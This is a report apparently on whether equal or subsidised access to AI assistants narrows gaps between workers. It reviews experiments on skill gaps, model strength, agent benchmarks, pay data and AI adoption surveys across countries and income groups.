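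Because everyone worked alone, combining the group averages can also show what happens when only some people have access to AI. Zero on this scale is the average score of less educated participants without AI.

| Who has the assistant | Less educated | More educated | Lead of the more educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Everyone | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Only the more educated | 0 | 1.382 | 1.382 |
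| Only the less educated | 1.242 | 0.548 | −0.694 |

If only the more educated have the assistant, their lead is two and a half times as large as when nobody has one. This is a better argument for universal access than the 75 per cent figure, because it compares a country where everyone has an assistant with one where only the better-off do. However, it supports access to a useful assistant but not specifically to the best one, because everyone who had AI in this experiment had the same model.

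The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Given the margin of error, the assistant could have reduced the gap by between about 0.17 and 0.65 SD, and the remaining gap of 0.139 SD could be due to chance. Cruces and colleagues estimate that 13 per cent of the group without the assistant used AI against the rules, while 16 per cent of those who had it never opened it during the task, so using the assistant probably helped more than the averages suggest.

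An AI model, GPT-5-mini, graded the replies and may have favoured text written by another model from the same company. However, two economics students graded a tenth of the replies by hand, without knowing who had used AI, and their marks had correlations above 0.9 with the model's. Grading by models from Anthropic and Google also showed nearly the same difference between the two education groups.

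### What people did with the assistant

The chat logs help explain why the gap narrowed and why some of it may have remained. Both groups sent about three messages and asked for help with about 61 per cent of the task's parts. Two-thirds of the people who used the assistant told it to draft the reply, and 64 per cent pasted its text whole into their answer. The assistant therefore did the work of organizing an argument or writing a formal email for people who struggle with it.

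More educated participants used the assistant somewhat better. They gave it more detailed instructions on how to reason about the problem and more often worked through an organized series of steps. Less educated participants were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the whole text unchanged. Differences in how people used the assistant account for almost half of the variation in their scores, but this is only a correlation, since someone who would have written a good reply alone may also write good prompts.

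Right after the task, Cruces and colleagues tested whether participants understood what they had sent, much of which was copied. Without the assistant, everyone had to explain the root cause of the problem, as if their boss had asked in person, and answer two multiple-choice questions. Among less educated participants, those who had worked with AI scored 0.171 SD higher than those who had worked without it. Among the more educated, the gain was 0.071 SD, which could be chance. On average, having the assistant during the task did not leave people knowing less about the problem.

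But the more educated group was clearly ahead again on these questions, by 0.300 SD among people who had worked alone and 0.200 SD among people who had worked with AI. The difference between those two leads could also be due to chance. Most of the equalizing effect seems to last only as long as people have access to AI. A government that wanted to keep the effect would have to pay for continuing use, since little of the effect would remain after a free trial.

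Among people who asked for a lot of help, those who worked quickly on the task and those who took longer wrote equally good replies, but the slower group scored 0.732 SD on the later questions, compared with 0.065 SD for the faster group. People chose their own pace, so the slower group may have scored higher because they were more interested.

### When stronger people gain more

Unlike the Argentine participants, business owners do not receive every fact they need, and their problems do not have a right answer. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 Kenyans who ran small businesses such as fast-food stands, poultry farms and computer shops. A random group got free, unlimited use of a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp. The others got a standard business guide, which almost none of them mentioned using. The researchers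 then surveyed both groups about revenue and profit four times over two months.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found that an AI assistant had no clear average effect on how businesses performed. According to the paper's final version, however, the assistant made initially weaker businesses do nearly 10 per cent worse, while initially stronger ones may have done over 15 per cent better.

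Weak and strong owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which ones owners followed. Weaker owners tended to choose generic ones, such as cutting prices and buying advertising, which cost money and may not suit the business. Stronger owners chose specific ones, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or offering a new car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

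Free and equal access made the weaker half poorer in this experiment, which seriously challenges the expectation that access alone will reduce inequality. The experiment does not show that AI advice harms weak businesses in general, because the estimates for each half are imprecise, two months is a short time for a business, and the researchers had instructed the assistant to offer three to five suggestions at a time. A stronger model might make fewer bad suggestions, but owners would still have to choose which ones to follow.

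Skill in using AI may matter separately from skill at the task. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group averaged 56 per cent on the final exam and the other group 48 per cent, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

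Students with high grades did not gain detectably more from ChatGPT than students with low grades, and neither did students who already knew more about the subject. Students who were good at writing prompts and checking the answers did gain more. Anand and Idan conclude that this skill, which ordinary exams do not measure, is a new source of inequality.

Their evidence for this is thin. They don't report the size of the effect, and they contradict themselves about how they measured the skill. They first list it among the abilities that students rated in themselves, but later write that they inferred it from students' behaviour instead. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, so the students who finished in each group may not have been comparable. A sample of 179 could also be too small to detect a real difference between students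 with high and low grades. And because the course was about language models, students who were good at using them may have been more interested in it.

Some beginners in the ChatGPT group also received a list of the main topics and the order to study them in. They averaged 45 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for beginners with ChatGPT alone, and the list seemed to help the least skilled AI users most. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The results for the list fall just short of statistical significance, but they are worth following up because adding such a guide to a public scheme would cost almost nothing. Cruces and colleagues also gave their participants extra help, in the form of a short tutorial and an assistant with the report already loaded. That may be one reason clumsy prompts did less damage in Argentina.

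Evidence on experience is also divided. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognize AI-written code and ran it on the public work of about 160,000 software developers from 2019 to 2024. They compared each American developer's output in quarters of heavier and lighter AI use. Moving from no AI use to the American average at the end of 2024, when AI wrote about 29 per cent of the code they examined, was associated with a 3.6 per cent rise in contributions. Senior developers accounted for the entire increase, and their own contributions rose by 6.2 per cent. Early-career developers showed no significant gain, even though newcomers used AI for 37 per cent of their code and the most experienced developers for 27 per cent.

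Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to spot mistakes in AI-written code. But Cruces and colleagues summarise experiments at three companies, with 4,867 developers in all, in which developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks and the less experienced gained most. The experiments are better evidence that AI caused the gains, because in Daniotti and colleagues' data, a developer who uses more AI in a given quarter may also be busier for some other reason. The Daniotti study covers far more people and measures actual use, but it counts contributions without measuring their quality. Its data also end before developers could hand a day's work to an agent.

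### Why the results differ

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) presents a model that can produce either narrowing or widening gaps. An earlier draft of the paper lists ten studies of generative AI. Gaps narrowed in seven, which covered advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving. They widened in the other three, which covered investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating.

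In the model, a job consists of two tasks, and a worker who is bad at either produces little. In the simplest version,

output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)

An assistant can do the first task at some level of ability. Workers hand the task over only if the assistant is better at it than they are. Suppose a strong worker has skills of 4 and 9 and so produces 6, while a weak worker has skills of 1 and 2.25 and so produces 1.5.

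| Assistant's ability at task 1 | Strong worker's output | Weak worker's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

An assistant with an ability of 4 doesn't help the strong worker but doubles the weak worker's output, which narrows the gap between them. An assistant with an ability of 16 helps both workers and makes them equally good at the first task. The strong worker is still better at the second task, and that advantage now matters more because there is more good work to combine it with, so the gap becomes wider than it was before either worker had AI.

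Benzell and Myers measure inequality by the gap, as most of the experiments do. The ratio is more encouraging, because the weak worker ends up producing half as much as the strong one instead of a quarter. But if a job's two tasks are harder to trade off against each other than this formula assumes, the ratio eventually rises again too.

The result also depends on whether the same people are good at both tasks. Suppose the strong worker has skills of 4 and 1 and produces 2, while the weak worker has skills of 1 and 2.25 and produces 1.5. An assistant that does the second task at a level of 2.25 raises the strong worker's output to 3 but leaves the weak worker's unchanged, so the gap grows from 0.5 to 1.5. An assistant that does the first task at a level of 4 raises the weak worker's output to 3, which puts the weak worker ahead. The gap can therefore narrow, widen or reverse, depending on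 what the assistant is good at.

Benzell and Myers tentatively suggest that most early experiments narrowed gaps between workers because AI was better than the weakest workers and worse than the best. People who are good at one mental skill are usually good at others. Among 1,618 working Americans, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between math and verbal scores on the SAT, the college entrance exam. But in a firm that hires people of similar overall ability, those who are better at one skill will tend to be worse at another, so an experiment on its staff may be a poor guide to the whole country.

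The model assumes that people use AI only when it is better than they are, so nobody in it can lose by having access. It therefore cannot explain why access hurt the weaker Kenyan businesses and the best Alibaba staff. To explain those losses, the model would have to allow for people misjudging when to rely on the assistant.

Its main lesson for policy is that these findings can go out of date. The assistants in these experiments ran on models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which are far weaker than the frontier models of late 2026. If current models have overtaken the best workers at drafting and analysis, differences in workers' skill at the tasks AI still does badly will matter more, and equal access may no longer narrow gaps as it did in Argentina. If AI improves at every part of a job, the model predicts that all workers will end up producing the same amount, but an employer could then get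 that output from the assistant alone.

### From task scores to pay

Lichtinger argues in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, for reasons like the following, that economists have read too much into the experiments. The experiments give everyone the same task, but in a law firm a junior associate drafts memos while a partner looks after clients. AI may help the associate more with each memo and still reduce the number of associates the firm needs. An experiment that gives people a tool and measures their work cannot detect an employer's decision not to hire them.

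AI may also affect gaps between occupations differently from gaps within them. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) compares pay in 767 American occupations with their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could help with or do. Better-paid occupations are generally more exposed, but median pay peaks at about $75,000 in occupations with middling exposure and falls to about $54,500 in the most exposed, close to the median for all occupations. So even if AI raises pay in every exposed job, the gains will not all go to the highest earners.

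Disadvantaged groups can still miss out on those gains. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026) finds that graduates from disadvantaged castes and tribes in India are largely missing from the well-paid occupations where AI could help most. A free assistant would not change which jobs those graduates can get unless it helped them qualify.

Lichtinger sees one way in which AI could reduce pay inequality. Lawyers, accountants and other experts earn more partly because few people can do their work. If AI lets more people do it, competition may bring the experts' pay down. In their research, he and Seyed Hosseini predict that this effect narrows pay gaps while AI's effect on productivity widens them. Lichtinger regards the net result as an open question.

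The first evidence from pay suggests that the gap between education levels has narrowed somewhat. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses American earnings data from 2018 to June 2026 to compare the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Before the release, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5 log points more pay in the most exposed occupations (a log point is roughly 1 per cent). That return then fell by 0.55 log points relative to the least exposed occupations. For someone with four more years of schooling than a colleague, the pay advantage would shrink from about 35 per cent to about 32 per cent.

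Their explanation is that AI supplies knowledge that people can write down and teach. A graduate with 12 units of this knowledge has 50 per cent more than a school-leaver with 8. If AI gives each of them another 20, the graduate has 32 and the school-leaver 28, a difference of only 14 per cent. Judgment learned on the job is harder for AI to supply, and it becomes more useful once everyone has the facts.

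The data on experience partly fit this account. In exposed occupations, the value of an extra year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people three years into their careers. It fell by 0.12 log points for people 25 years in, perhaps because some of their knowledge was of older ways of working.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked for other causes and found no similar shift before ChatGPT or at the start of the pandemic. Leaving out the technology sector changed little. However, they measured which jobs AI could affect, not which workers used it. The return to schooling also fell by only about 7 per cent, while AI closed 75 per cent of the gap in the Argentine experiment. The much smaller effect would be expected if many workers don't use AI, most jobs include tasks it cannot help with, and pay adjusts slowly.

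A pay gap can narrow without anyone gaining. In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026), wages in jobs exposed to AI rose for less educated workers, but the effect shrank with education and became negative for people with a master's degree or more. It was also sharply negative in the occupations with the most competition for jobs. When many people can do more of the same work and demand does not keep up, the price of that work falls, and employers and customers get most of the benefit.

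Earnings data also leave out people without jobs. Lichtinger reports that, in another study with Hosseini, junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that did not, while senior employment barely changed. AI may not explain the whole decline in such jobs, since *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* finds that it began before the technology was widely used. But if firms stop hiring their least experienced applicants, pay among the remaining staff can become more equal while the people they would have hired earn nothing. Free access to an assistant would do little for those applicants if employers already use AI for the work they hoped to do.

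## What a stronger model adds over a free one

Most experiments on AI and skill gaps, like the Argentine one, compare an assistant with no assistant, so a government cannot use them to decide whether to pay for a better model. For that, it needs experiments that randomly assign similar people to models of different strength and give them the same tasks.

The ideal trial would randomly assign people to free or paid plans and follow them for months, but no published study appears to have done this. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) asked participants to imagine using ChatGPT and choose between free, ad-funded and paid versions, so it can show people's preferences but not how much they would benefit. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (Bojinov, 2026) describes a registered company trial that compares custom-built agents with Microsoft's standard Copilot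 assistant, but it tests the design of the agents more than the strength of the model. A government could run the missing trial cheaply, since a $20-a-month plan for 1,000 people would cost $120,000 for six months. For now, the best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign which model people use.

### Professionals with thirteen models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Some worked without AI, and the others each had one of 13 models to help them. The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, which is a rough guide to a model's strength. Translators took about ten minutes per text without AI and seven with it. For each tenfold increase in a model's training compute, the translators using it worked 12.3 per cent faster and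 their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations.

Stronger models helped slow translators most. Merali divided the translators by how long they took to translate a first text without AI. A tenfold increase in compute saved the slower half 21.1 per cent of their time and the faster half 4.9 per cent, though the saving for the faster half could be due to chance. This is evidence for equal access, because the slower translators missed out on the most time savings when they had a weaker model. But Merali also estimates that models of the size used in the early customer-support and writing experiments would give translators about 55 and 73 per cent, respectively, of the gain from the strongest model tested.

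*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a second paper with the same main title, tested 13 models with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks, such as analysing an experiment or evaluating a vendor's contract, took about 26 minutes on average. People finished 8 per cent faster for each year newer their model was, which saves about two minutes on a 25-minute task. That estimate may be too high because Merali counts people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so the trend may include some of the gain from having any AI at all. The separate effect of a tenfold increase in compute was about 6 per cent, but chance alone would produce an effect that large about three times in ten.

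Experts graded the quality of the work out of 7. On analytical tasks, professionals without AI averaged 3.52 and those with AI averaged 4.34. The strength of the model they used made no difference. When Merali gave the same tasks to the models alone, grades rose steadily with compute, and the best models scored above 6. People therefore improved the work of weak models but made the work of strong models worse. A grade of 5 doubled the professionals' pay, so someone with one of the best models might have earned the bonus by pasting in its answer.

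Merali suggests that people can improve only on work slightly better than their own, and that they stop once the result seems good enough. Participants may also have described the task less fully than Merali did when testing the models alone. That would help explain why stronger models did improve translations, since pasting in the text gives the model nearly everything it needs.

### How users narrow the gap between models

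*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much of a stronger model's lead remains when people use the models in conversation. Participants answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with the help of either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, assigned at random. GPT-4o's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than Llama's when the models worked alone. Its lead fell to 9 points when people asked the questions, or to 5 if they first tried to answer by themselves. Users often left out details, which made the task harder for both models, but they also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o.

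*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed these data, adjusting for question difficulty and individual ability. It estimates that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 points and Llama by 16. The margins of error overlap, so it finds no clear advantage for either model. But if the 8-point difference is real, GPT-4o's benefit was one and a half times Llama's. Llama also led people to abandon a correct answer more often, on 12.3 per cent of questions compared with 8.6 per cent for GPT-4o.

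In health, a model's knowledge can be almost irrelevant if the patient leaves out a symptom. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults imaginary medical cases and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Given the full case, the three models tested named a relevant condition 91 to 99 per cent of the time. People using those models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, which was worse than a control group who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. A model with more medical knowledge would not have helped these people, though one that asked better questions might have.

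*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the studies that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

A stronger model can even make results worse if people trust it too much, as Qi and Wang (2026) show mathematically in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In a simplified example, a weak assistant makes a serious error in 20 of every 100 letters, and its user checks every letter and catches three-quarters of the errors, so 5 remain. A stronger assistant makes only 8 errors, but its user checks only a quarter of the letters and catches 1.5 errors on average, so 6.5 remain. The second user saves time, and in Qi and Wang's model people use saved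 time to take on more projects, but their total output can still fall if they overrate the AI.

People can also learn to get more from a better model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,893 people made at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. People using DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than people using the older DALL-E 2, although nobody knew which one they had. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, they got only about half of the improvement. The other half came from people adjusting their prompts after seeing what the newer model could do. A plan that allows only a few messages to the best model may therefore give people too little practice to benefit from it.

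### When an agent does the whole job

In all these experiments, a person used the model's output to produce the result. When an agent does the whole job, differences between models can affect the customer much more.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index to measure how often agents can do this. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's and count it as a success if a client would find it at least as good.

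In October 2025, the best agent completed 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by mid-2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 99 projects, or 41.3 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 51 and GPT-6 Astra completed 50. A customer with Fable 5.2 could therefore delegate about twice as many of these projects as a customer with either of the other two.

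The gap is much smaller on some other tests in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page that gives the November results.

| Type of task | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% |
| Programming by agents (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% |
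| Reading charts (Chartography) | 73.4% | 64.4% | 71.0% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% |

Opus 5.5 even came out slightly ahead on one test of office work that ranks models by head-to-head comparison. Anthropic itself recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday programming and office work. But the table leaves out the smaller models on free plans, so it doesn't show how far behind free users are. That gap is probably larger than the gaps between these three models, which are all near the frontier.

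In Merali's experiment with consultants, analysts and managers, newer models sped up analytical tasks by about 11 per cent a year but had no clear effect on tasks that required other software. Participants used a text chat with few tools, so they had to operate the other software themselves. These results seem to contradict the idea that the frontier matters most for long jobs, but they are weak evidence about agents that can operate the software for people.

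### Why an everyday question shows so little difference

A stronger model cannot do better on a question that a weaker one already answers correctly. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 family. The largest model took more than four times as much chip time to train as the next largest, but scored only 1.7 points higher on a test of school mathematics problems and 2.6 points higher on a broad test of knowledge.

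A small difference in reliability at each step can become a large one over a long job. Suppose one model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 97 per cent, and a single mistake spoils the job. If errors are independent, the first model would complete a 50-step job about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and the second about 22 per cent (0.97⁵⁰).

| Steps in the job | Stronger model | Weaker model |
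|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% |

A user would hardly notice the difference between a free model and a stronger one on a single question, but would succeed almost three times as often with the stronger model when delegating a 50-step job. Real agents can find and correct some of their own mistakes, which reduces this advantage.

However, the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some programming work in minutes that would have taken a person hours. A policy that reserved frontier models for long tasks would therefore exclude some people who need them.

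Paying customers do not always choose the strongest model for simpler work. In Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, Opus, then the strongest class of model available, accounted for 51 per cent of use on paid accounts, according to PPC Land. The Decoder reports that customers chose it for 55 per cent of programming tasks and 45 per cent of educational ones. Some customers probably chose weaker models to save their allowance, so these figures are only a rough guide to what people need.

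### Having an agent, a good one, or fifty

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways access can be unequal. Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all, which depends on price, language, skill and whether a company offers one. Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and behavioural tendencies, such as how aggressively it negotiates. Quantity is how many agents a person can run. Access tiers restrict all three, and a policy that improves one may leave the others unchanged.

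Quantity can partly make up for quality. Suppose two freelancers use the same agent, which has a 5 per cent chance of completing a commission acceptably. One can afford a single attempt, and the other can afford 50 and keep the best. If each attempt is independent, the second freelancer's chance of getting at least one acceptable result is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ = 0.92

That is 18 times the first freelancer's chance, and better than a single attempt with a model that succeeds 41 per cent of the time.

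This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that the freelancer can tell which result is best. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 per cent. The judge must therefore have accepted at least 12 per cent of the bad work. If the second freelancer picks at random from the results accepted by a judge that passes all good work and 12 per cent of bad work, the chance of sending the client acceptable work falls to 30 per cent.

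Repeated attempts may also fail for the same reason. Suppose the agent has an even chance of success on one task in ten and no chance on the others. Its average success rate per attempt is still 5 per cent, but with 50 attempts at each task it would complete only 10 per cent of them.

| | One attempt | Fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, perfect choice of the best | 5% | 92% |
| Independent attempts, unreliable judge | 5% | 30% |
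| Most commissions beyond the agent, perfect choice | 5% | 10% |

Sharp and colleagues make a similar point about teams of agents, citing research in which returns fall sharply when the agents are alike and fall less when they differ in model, tools or role. The Center for AI Safety got better results by having one agent criticize another's work until the critic approved it.

Cost limits the advantage too. The Center allowed most models up to $50 per project and Fable 5 up to $150. Fifty attempts at $50 would cost $2,500, more than four times the average price of hiring the professional. Repeated attempts make most sense when each one is cheap and a program can check the answer, for example by running tests on software or verifying a formal mathematical proof.

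Usage limits can also make a single attempt worse, because models often do better when they generate more text before answering. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five levels of effort. The highest level used 11 times as many tokens as the lowest and raised the model's score on a combined set of tests from 58 to 66. Moving from the second-highest level to the highest added one point and cost $1.04 more per task. A moderate allowance would therefore give people most of what the model can do.

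### Which uses need the frontier

A good model without tight usage limits is probably enough for understanding a letter from a landlord, revising for an exam, translating a short text or drafting a job application. The person still has to supply the facts and judge the answer, so much of a stronger model's advantage may not show up in the result. Running out of messages can do more harm than having a weaker model. By Merali's estimates for translators, someone who had the strongest model for half of their texts and nothing for the rest would get half of its full benefit, while someone with unlimited use of a smaller model would get 55 to 73 per cent.

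Frontier access matters more when people delegate a whole task to AI and the result must meet a professional standard, such as building software, designing a product or carrying out a research project. It also matters for problems that weaker models cannot solve even with repeated attempts, and perhaps for contests and negotiations in which a person needs a better agent than the other side has. Large companies can usually pay for these uses, while freelancers, small businesses, independent researchers and students doing advanced technical work are the most likely to go without.

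These categories will change as models improve. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra now complete more freelance projects than Fable 5, which led in mid-2026, and cheaper models may soon do the same. But a freelancer bidding for work today has to compete with people who already have Fable 5.2.

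## Who goes without, and what earlier subsidies changed

A freelancer who cannot afford the best agent probably has a free account with at least one AI company. About half of American adults don't use a chatbot, and the share is higher in poorer countries. A subsidy mainly helps people who are held back by the price. Governments have tried to close similar gaps with home computers, school laptops and cheap internet, and researchers have measured what several of those programmes achieved.

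### Three levels of the digital divide

The "digital divide" originally meant the gap between people who had computers and internet connections and people who did not. *Can affordable internet increase employment opportunities for low-income workers?* (Galperin, Bar and Chavez Penate, 2025) sets out the three levels that researchers now distinguish: having a device and a connection, having the skill to use them well, and benefiting from them, such as by getting a job. Communication scholars Eszter Hargittai and Jan van Dijk did much to move the field beyond counting connections. Their work is part of a large literature on the "Matthew effect", the tendency of people who start with more money, education and skill to gain more from going online.

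The same levels apply to AI. A retired bus driver who has never opened ChatGPT lacks access in practice, even though it is free. A free account might help him if someone showed him how to use it, but the weaker Kenyan business owners already had one and did not benefit.

### Any use, frequent use and paid use

How many people go without AI depends on what counts as using it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February, found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them every day. In March, half of adults had used an AI service in the past week, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026). SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) put weekly use at 65 per cent in May. Some of the difference between the Ipsos and SSRS figures may reflect growth in use, since Digital Applied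 (2026), a marketing company's blog, gives SSRS's February figure as 52 per cent.

Only 3 per cent of American households pay for AI for personal use, according to CPTV's *A handful of American households pay for AI*. Employers pay for some other people's access. Half of American employees use AI at work at least occasionally, and 28 per cent use it daily or weekly, according to a Gallup poll reported in Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

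Paid use of AI rises with income, but not by much until the top income group. Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens* analyses purchases on people's own cards in early 2026. In the income groups below $150,000, between about 2.4 and 3.7 per cent of consumers paid for an AI subscription, and even above that level only about 5 per cent did.

Rich and poor Americans differ more in which assistant they use. The Decoder's *Survey finds Claude's weekly active users in the US skew far wealthier* reports that 80 per cent of Claude's American users live in households with more than $100,000 a year, compared with 56 per cent of Gemini's and 37 per cent of Meta AI's. The Claude figure is uncertain because Ipsos (2026) interviewed only 2,021 people for the poll and, by Pew's count, at most about a tenth of Americans use Claude.

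Digital Applied cites a 2025 Brookings analysis in which 57 per cent of Americans had used generative AI for personal purposes, compared with 67 per cent of those with a bachelor's degree. If a little over a third of adults have degrees, about 51 per cent of those without one had used it.

Age makes a much larger difference. According to the Pew Research Center, 61 per cent of Americans under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19 per cent of those aged 65 and over. In 2023, the shares were 33 and 4 per cent. The gap has grown from 29 to 42 percentage points, although the ratio between the two shares has fallen from about eight to about three.

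Figures for rich and poor countries have the same problem. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI in the Global North (mostly rich countries) and the Global South. The table combines these estimates with 2025 figures from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026).

| | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
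|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio has hardly changed, because use has grown at almost the same rate in both groups, so poor countries have kept roughly the same relative position.

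The differences between individual countries are larger. The United Arab Emirates leads with 70.1 per cent, while the United States ranks 21st with 31.3 per cent, according to Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026). The American figure is well below what surveys find. These are Microsoft's estimates, based on data that its own software collects and adjusted for the devices people have and for internet access, so the comparisons between countries are probably more reliable than the totals.

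Use of Claude is more uneven still. In 2025, Anthropic compared each country's use of Claude with its working-age population. Singapore's use was 4.6 times what would be expected from its population, India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's was 0.2 times, so use per person was 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Anthropic also found that countries with 1 per cent more GDP per person tended to have 0.7 per cent more use per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7 ≈ 5).

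Anthropic (2026) estimated in January that use per person would even out across the United States in two to five years if recent trends continued. It also found that coursework made up a larger share of use in the poorest countries than anywhere else, so students there may be among the first to benefit from better access.

### Why workers in the same job differ

People in different countries and income groups also do different jobs, some of which give them more reason to use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, accounted for this by comparing Danes in the same occupation. About a year after ChatGPT's release, they surveyed 18,000 workers in 11 occupations it could affect and linked the answers to official records. About half had used ChatGPT, ranging from 79 per cent of software developers to 34 per cent of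 financial advisers. Only 6 per cent had a Plus subscription.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have tried ChatGPT at work. The gap remained between coworkers who did similar work. Younger and less experienced workers used it more, which should have helped the people with the most to learn. But users already earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT existed, despite having spent less time in their jobs.

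Price cannot explain these gaps, because ChatGPT had a free version. Ignorance of its benefits does not explain them well either. On average, workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time they needed for more than a third of their tasks, according to Chicago Booth, Humlum's business school. Yet 50 to 60 per cent of workers who thought it could halve the time for a particular task did not intend to use it. Humlum and Vestergaard also told some workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT would save them. These workers became more optimistic about the savings but no more likely to start using it.

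Many workers said that their employers restricted the use of AI or that they needed training. Fear of losing their jobs to AI did not explain the reluctance. A government could address the restrictions and the need for training without paying for subscriptions, for example by letting its own employees use an assistant and giving them time to learn. But these results describe ChatGPT's first year, and Humlum told PsyPost that the gaps could later narrow or widen.

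### What keeps people away

Pew asked people who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons. Six in ten called lack of interest a major reason. Worries about privacy and accuracy came next. Less than a third said that not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason, and less than a fifth said the same of fear that others would judge them. People could give several major reasons, so the shares overlap, but they suggest that lack of need matters most in the United States, followed by lack of trust and then lack of skill.

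About seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year, while 16 per cent thought it somewhat likely and 5 per cent highly likely. Since non-users are about half of all adults, those who thought they were likely to start make up only about a tenth of adults.

People who say they are "not interested" may have considered what an assistant does and found no use for it, or they may never have seen it do anything useful. The second possibility supports the merit-good argument that people cannot judge AI's value before trying it. The Danish experiment doesn't rule this out, because it gave workers information about ChatGPT rather than practice with it. An inexpensive test would be to sit non-users down with an assistant and a problem of their own, such as a confusing pension letter, and see how many were still using it three months later.

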